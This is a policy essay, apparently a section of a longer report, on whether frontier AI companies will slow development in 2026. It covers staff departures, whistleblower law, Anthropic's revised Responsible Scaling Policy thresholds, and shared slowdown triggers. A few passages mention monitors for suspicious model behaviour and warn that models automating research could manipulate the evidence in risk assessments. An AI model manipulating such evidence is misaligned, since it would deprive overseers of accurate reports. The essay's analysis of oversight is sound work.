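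No employee is known to have quit in protest against the slowdowns of 2026. Coxon and Robinson left because they thought their companies were being reckless. This is only weak evidence that pauses don't drive employees away, because people who leave for a faster company have no reason to announce it, and the pauses lasted only weeks. Anthropic's shares also rose on the day it announced its longest delay.

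### Who remains after cautious people go

If the most cautious employees are also the most likely to quit, a company's staff becomes less cautious over time, even without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers are especially cautious, that 25% of them leave each year compared with 10% of the others, and that 10% of replacements are cautious. The company would have 163 cautious researchers after one year and 84 after five.

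OpenAI's history partly fits this pattern. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at the AI Futures Project, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the about 30 people working on the long-term safety of advanced AI had left. He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on remaining staff who tried to publish research about risks. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, left in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team.

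But Leike joined Anthropic. When cautious employees move between frontier developers, they shift caution from one company to another, which may help explain why the share of staff who signed the July letter was three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI. Frontier developers as a group become less cautious only if these employees leave the frontier altogether, as Coxon did. The company they join may be more willing to slow down, but it can delay frontier progress only by the length of its lead, and the companies they left have fewer people who would want to follow its example.

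The selection effect also has limits, because incidents and failed tests can persuade people who weren't especially worried when they joined. Two years after many of its safety staff left, OpenAI paused some of its training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Should people who put safety first leave?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind today's AI models, addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026) to the researchers he had trained. He wrote that he had ignored warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He argued that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the claim that a particular company or country has to win because it is more responsible, arguing that none of them is ready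 to build AI safely.

Bengio admits there are real reasons to stay at AI companies, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He also has an interest in whether employees leave, because he was inviting readers to join organisations like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. LawZero does offer them an alternative, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

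Hirschman argued that people can't escape an organisation that endangers everyone by leaving it. Unlike a customer who stops buying a bad product, an official who resigns from a government heading for war still has to live through the war. He thought that the more dangerous a powerful country's course became, the more it needed some sensible people to remain in office, even if they had to compromise. The same argument supports Hubinger's decision to stay. When Anthropic paused its risky training environments in August, it needed people who could find the faults and build a better monitor.

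People can also use this reasoning to justify never leaving. Coxon told *Time*, in a passage Bengio quotes, that colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and kept their heads down, even though some saw a decent chance that "the whole thing just spirals out of control". Staying in order to speak up makes sense only for people who do speak up and have decided in advance what would make them leave.

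The answer also depends on a person's job. In the simple model where progress is proportional to labour^0.55, a company that lost a tenth of its research labour would see its software progress slow by about 6%, at least until it hired replacements or gave the work to agents. A pretraining researcher who leaves the industry therefore slows progress a little, though one who joins a rival may not slow it at all. When a safety researcher quits, capabilities research continues as before, and the company loses some of the work that a slowdown is supposed to make time for. Bengio's appeal is most convincing for people who care about safety but work on making models more capable. Safety researchers have a better case for staying, as long as managers act on what they find.

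### What protects someone who speaks out

An employee who sees alarming evidence can also report it outside the company. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements prevented this, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They also said ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, while much of what worried them was legal.

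Money had also kept some people quiet. In its exit papers, OpenAI had threatened to take back vested shares from departing employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. After this became public in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the threat and released former staff from the agreements. The pseudonymous writer gwern objects that, as of July 2025, OpenAI could still stop them from ever selling their shares.

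California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from punishing some employees for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. The employees need reasonable cause to believe this, but not proof. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

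This protection is poorly suited to evidence of acceleration. An engineer might find, for example, that AI has doubled the speed of the company's research. Faster research isn't illegal, and it may be hard to present as a specific danger when no single model is dangerous yet. The SB 53 provision also covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an ordinary pretraining researcher might not qualify. The engineer would have a stronger claim if the company had publicly misrepresented the risk, because the law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In the European Union, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but they too are designed for reporting broken rules.

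SB 53's protected channels don't include journalists or safety nonprofits. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who allegedly gave confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) quotes the company as saying they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the information was, so outsiders can't tell whether the three were trying to warn anyone. Whether or not they were, other employees may become more careful about what they share. Embedded evaluators partly avoid this problem because staff can speak to them with the company's permission.

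### Which pressure is stronger?

So far, employees have put more pressure on companies to protect them than to slow them down. In 2023, more than 90% of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and they got what they demanded within days. In 2026, about 4% of the people in Trask's count signed a letter that made no demands of their employers. Coxon, Robinson and the staff who spoke to Mills added to the public pressure for caution, but no company is known to have slowed down because employees threatened to quit otherwise.

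The comparison rests on a single revolt, which was provoked by a dismissal. Staff are probably more willing to accept a slowdown if it is short, leaders they trust propose it, and they understand the reason for it. The August pauses met all three conditions. OpenAI's board in 2023 failed badly on the last two. A long pause by one company based on ambiguous data would be much harder to defend to staff, especially if the share price fell while rivals were hiring. If every leading developer slowed down together, employees would have fewer places to go, and the pressure against slowing would weaken.

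Employees may also have less power later. In August, OpenAI's agents were already running for three times as many hours as its researchers worked. As agents take over more of the research, a company can more easily do without any particular employee, including those who want it to slow down. The 546 people at Anthropic who signed the July letter could still threaten to leave together unless the company kept to a longer waiting period or a research compute cap, much as OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023. No group of employees is known to have used such a threat to seek a slowdown.

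## Do written commitments make companies likely to slow down when it hurts?

People can hold a company to a slowdown only if it has promised one. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

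The original policy's if-then commitments required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. A later version added a threshold for automated AI research, and in November 2026 Anthropic concluded that it had met this threshold. Even so, the policy probably didn't require the company to slow down.

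### How Anthropic met its own threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has to satisfy three conditions:

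1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the best pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. The automation of research or engineering could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

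Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding standard. Suppose a company normally triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient each year, a ninefold gain overall. To double its rate, it would have to fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain. Anthropic stresses that doubling researchers' productivity might not achieve this.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces Anthropic's assessment through three versions of the prospectus for its share sale. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

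The day before, Anthropic had written in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. This doesn't contradict the later statement, which was about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model. As Zinner points out, benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a rule that allows forecasts can take effect earlier. A company might slow down in response to such early evidence.

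A forecast is also harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It stopped METR from publishing the company's forecasts, among other material. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, which may be why the admission appeared there first.

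### What the policy requires next

At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious research on security and more systematic tests of its models' alignment. It also aims for an "eyes on everything" state, keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It wants its own testers to get better at bypassing its safeguards than all its bug bounty participants combined. These measures could make automated research safer, but they don't slow it down.

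The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Under these, every developer at the same threshold should be able to argue convincingly that neither its own insiders nor even attackers backed by powerful states could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models haven't acquired dangerous goals. The controls on insiders should extend to the chief executive. But Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

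Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals:

- Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It will then hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
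- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then hold back until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither situation seems to have existed in November 2026. OpenAI was too close behind for Anthropic to be sure of a significant lead. Anthropic could also hardly have had strong evidence that OpenAI had contained the risk. Curi and colleagues report that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

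The two promises therefore don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless or can't show that it is careful. That is the most important case and the one in which slowing down hurts most, yet the policy requires less of Anthropic as the race gets closer.

Twenty days after announcing that it had met the threshold, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run and began its trial of a 14-day waiting period. The timing makes it more likely that acceleration was one of the reasons, although Amodei attributed the delay to security and alignment. Anthropic chose these measures itself. Its policy page, updated two days later, still listed the July version as current, so the waiting period was not yet a written rule there.

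### What happened to the promise to pause?

Anthropic's earlier promise was much stronger. According to the policy's change log, the October 2024 version kept a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, acknowledges that the old policy committed the company to making its own models acceptably safe, whatever its competitors did.

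The February version replaced this with the two promises that depend on rivals. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive", and the documents support that description. In April, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. In the current version, Anthropic goes slightly further, saying it "would strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. But a company is always free to pause, so this wording adds little that anyone could hold Anthropic to.

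Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A slower laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had introduced the safeguards anyway, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade other companies or governments to act.

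Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

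Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument against a long pause by one company, but a much weaker one against a pause of a few weeks, which a company with a lead of a few months can take without falling behind.

The firm promise that Anthropic removed in its 2026 revision was also incomplete. Anthropic had defined safeguards in detail only for the lower levels of danger and had left those for the higher levels, the most important ones, largely undefined. It could have kept the promise by setting easy requirements for the higher levels, but says it rejected this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

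### How often did the threshold change?

| Version | Threshold for automated AI research | When Anthropic promises to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development | Whenever adequate safeguards are missing |
| March 2025 | Two levels: AI that can do all entry-level AI research, and AI that dramatically speeds up the combined growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency | As before |
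| February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | If it has a clear lead, or if all close rivals can show they have contained the risk |
| April 2026 | The same doubling, now explicitly of AI capabilities and not of researchers' productivity | As in February |
| July 2026 | AI that can replace all research staff, or a doubling likely to lead to further acceleration | As in February |

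Anthropic changed the threshold's wording three times in the year it met the threshold. On 10 February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold as it was then worded, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy.

The July change mattered most. Under the new wording, a speedup from AI doesn't count if the overall pace stays the same, a case Anthropic had considered. Suppose a company's best pace without AI was 10 units of progress a year. New ideas then become harder to find, so its researchers would manage only 5 without AI, but AI brings them back to 10. AI has doubled the company's progress, but only to its earlier pace.

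Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue at a steady rate, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That is a fair reason for a rule about speed, but a company in this position would depend on AI for half its progress, and people there might already be losing track of how their models are built. Anthropic warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes on more of its work.

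The difficulty of measuring what the threshold covers explains Anthropic's changes to it better than a wish to avoid crossing it. If the July change was meant to avoid crossing it, it didn't work, since Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed it by 15 July, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned the other way. Meeting the threshold had also become less burdensome by the time Anthropic declared it met, and a company can report honestly against a threshold more easily when the result doesn't force it to stop.

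In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he no longer takes companies' written commitments literally "in either direction". If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects developers to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold, even if it technically hasn't. He would prefer companies to keep to their thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count. Otherwise, outsiders learn what the company's leaders believe but can't rely on the written rule.

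### Who decides?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public purpose. They need approval from the board and the trust only if the assessment relies heavily on comparing the danger from Anthropic's models with the danger that other companies' models already pose.

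This is a sensible check on the argument that a rival would build the same thing anyway. But management writes the assessment, so it first decides whether it is relying on that argument. If management concludes that the risk is low in itself, it can go ahead without anyone else's approval.

Anthropic's policy covers internal use mainly by requiring reports. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly more risk than those it has already analysed, either through automated research or serious misbehaviour. Its regular risk reports must also include any model that poses such extra risk, and at a minimum any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic can keep using the model while it writes the analysis, so the model could do a month of research before the public learns of the risk.

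The quality of these assessments has varied. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim, in the February 2026 report, that the risk was very low. The claim may still have been true, and METR agreed with the company's low estimate in the August report. But a company that assesses its own risks can reach a convenient conclusion before it has the evidence.

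AI could make this problem worse. Anthropic warns that once AI automates much of research, models may also produce much of the analysis in risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) already includes a section in which Claude reviews one of the company's assessments.

Anthropic's threshold does strengthen one outside check. If a report covers models that cross the threshold and Anthropic has cut information readers need to judge the risk, at least one outside organisation must review a nearly complete version and publish its opinion. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. However, Anthropic had also promised to show the full report to all staff with regular clearance, and in July it reduced that guarantee to only 200 employees, saying some of the information is too sensitive to share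 widely.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a stronger effect, because it required the company to halt further development of Astra in August until safeguards were ready. But OpenAI's senior management also decides when safeguards are good enough, and the company released the model within four weeks. A strict rule can therefore cause a real but short pause if the people who want to resume also judge whether the conditions for resuming are met.

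### Would anyone keep a stricter promise?

Sceptics can point out that a company bears only a small part of the harm a catastrophe would do, while a pause would lose it sales and perhaps its lead. The company also judges its own models and can rewrite its rules before following them hurts its business. The February revision fits this account well, because Anthropic weakened its promise just as the promise was becoming relevant.

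In October, Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinise AI companies, included Anthropic's revision of its safety policy in a list of complaints about the company. The list, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also includes $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on accelerating AI research, and Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that some of these were ordinary business and accepted that Anthropic could have handled others better. He defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility.

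Flexibility is useful while a company is still learning how to measure a risk, but it undermines a promise meant to rule out some of the company's choices in advance. If managers can reconsider a commitment whenever keeping it would hurt the company, outsiders should expect them to act as they would have without it.

The strongest reply is that companies did make some sacrifices in 2026. OpenAI interrupted its training and shelved a model, and Anthropic delayed a pretraining run that its policy probably didn't require it to delay. Amodei's own list of sacrifices includes his refusal to sell to companies based in China and strict filters on biology questions, which inconvenience legitimate users. It also includes the delay to Mythos, which Anthropic held back for four months, according to *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees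 that these decisions were sacrifices, but thinks that in several cases Anthropic had no choice for other reasons.

The revised policy may also be more honest. If Anthropic was never going to stop for long while OpenAI continued, the old promise misled anyone who relied on it, including officials who might have thought the industry had a way to stop itself. The new policy makes clear that it doesn't. It also requires Anthropic to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

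Anthropic says the old promise forced it to build better safeguards, because teams knew that a model couldn't launch without them. The new policy relies partly on a published roadmap of goals instead of firm requirements. Anthropic grades itself against these goals, and missing one is embarrassing but doesn't stop a launch.

The events of 2026 suggest that a written promise has some effect when keeping it means a delay of weeks. There is no example of a frontier developer keeping a promise when that meant losing the lead, and Anthropic removed its clearest promise of that kind before anyone could test it.

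### Boards and trusts

If a company can rewrite its own commitment, only the embarrassment of doing so holds the company to it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust can demand an outside review of a risk report, but the policy doesn't let it veto policy changes. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning.

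Anthropic could make its promises harder to abandon in the middle of a race by giving the trust that veto, or by waiting several months before any weaker rule took effect. But formal power isn't always enough. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman in 2023, yet staff and investors got the decision reversed within days.

### The White House accord

Six companies have also made voluntary commitments to the US government in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

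These deadlines concern who checks the companies, and they don't set a level of danger at which a company has to slow down. Still, auditors could make other promises harder to break without anyone noticing. For example, an auditor could confirm that a company had kept a new model away from its capabilities researchers for 14 days. The January standards will matter more if they require companies to give auditors the records needed for such checks. But because the accord is voluntary, a company that found it too burdensome could presumably leave and lose mainly its reputation and the government's goodwill.

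### State law

Anthropic notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. But the company meets these requirements partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Calvin complains that the compliance framework is weaker and contains no binding rules on internal deployment.

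If he is right, the state can enforce the document with the least about automated AI research. A company has a reason to arrange things this way, because it would be worse off for writing an ambitious policy if the law required it to follow that policy. Legislators could remove this incentive by setting minimum contents for every framework, including rules on internal use.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements might deter a company from secretly breaking a promise, but it wouldn't stop the company from openly withdrawing the promise, as Anthropic did in February.

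### A waiting period in federal law

A law that applied to every US developer would solve more of the problem. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is part of an outline for federal legislation that also covers risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and wider limits on the pace of AI. He calls Anthropic's measures first steps towards this framework and hopes "to formalize" them over time.

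Under such a law, Anthropic wouldn't need to find out whether its American competitors were also slowing down, since they would all face the same penalty if they didn't. The law wouldn't apply to Chinese developers. Management could no longer remove the rule on its own, but companies could still lobby Congress to weaken it.

Federal law can also lower standards if it overrides stronger state laws. Calvin objected that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. By November, he was arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees, and would let federal law override state rules on frontier AI only on the specific points the federal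 law covers.

### Shared triggers

Companies could also agree to slow down at the same point. Pachocki wants the industry to adopt shared safety standards, and his proposal to limit pretraining by perplexity would give every developer the same trigger. Kahn reports that Pachocki also called for mandatory rules, and that OpenAI admitted it did "not yet know how" to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. That is a good reason to choose the trigger before any developer reaches full recursive self-improvement.

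Anthropic's threshold wouldn't work as a shared trigger, because it depends on each company's own history. Suppose one company's best annual gain without AI was ninefold and another's was fourfold. The first would reach the threshold at 81-fold a year and the second at 16-fold. The second company would therefore have to slow down at 16-fold, while the first could continue until its annual gain was about five times as large.

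A shared trigger should therefore be an absolute level that outsiders can measure, such as a score on a common test or an amount of computing power. Such a trigger would also strengthen Anthropic's conditional promises. Anthropic has to match its competitors' precautions only when it has strong evidence of them, and a public trigger with independent checks could provide that evidence. But an agreement among the companies might break antitrust law, so it would be safest for a government to set the trigger.
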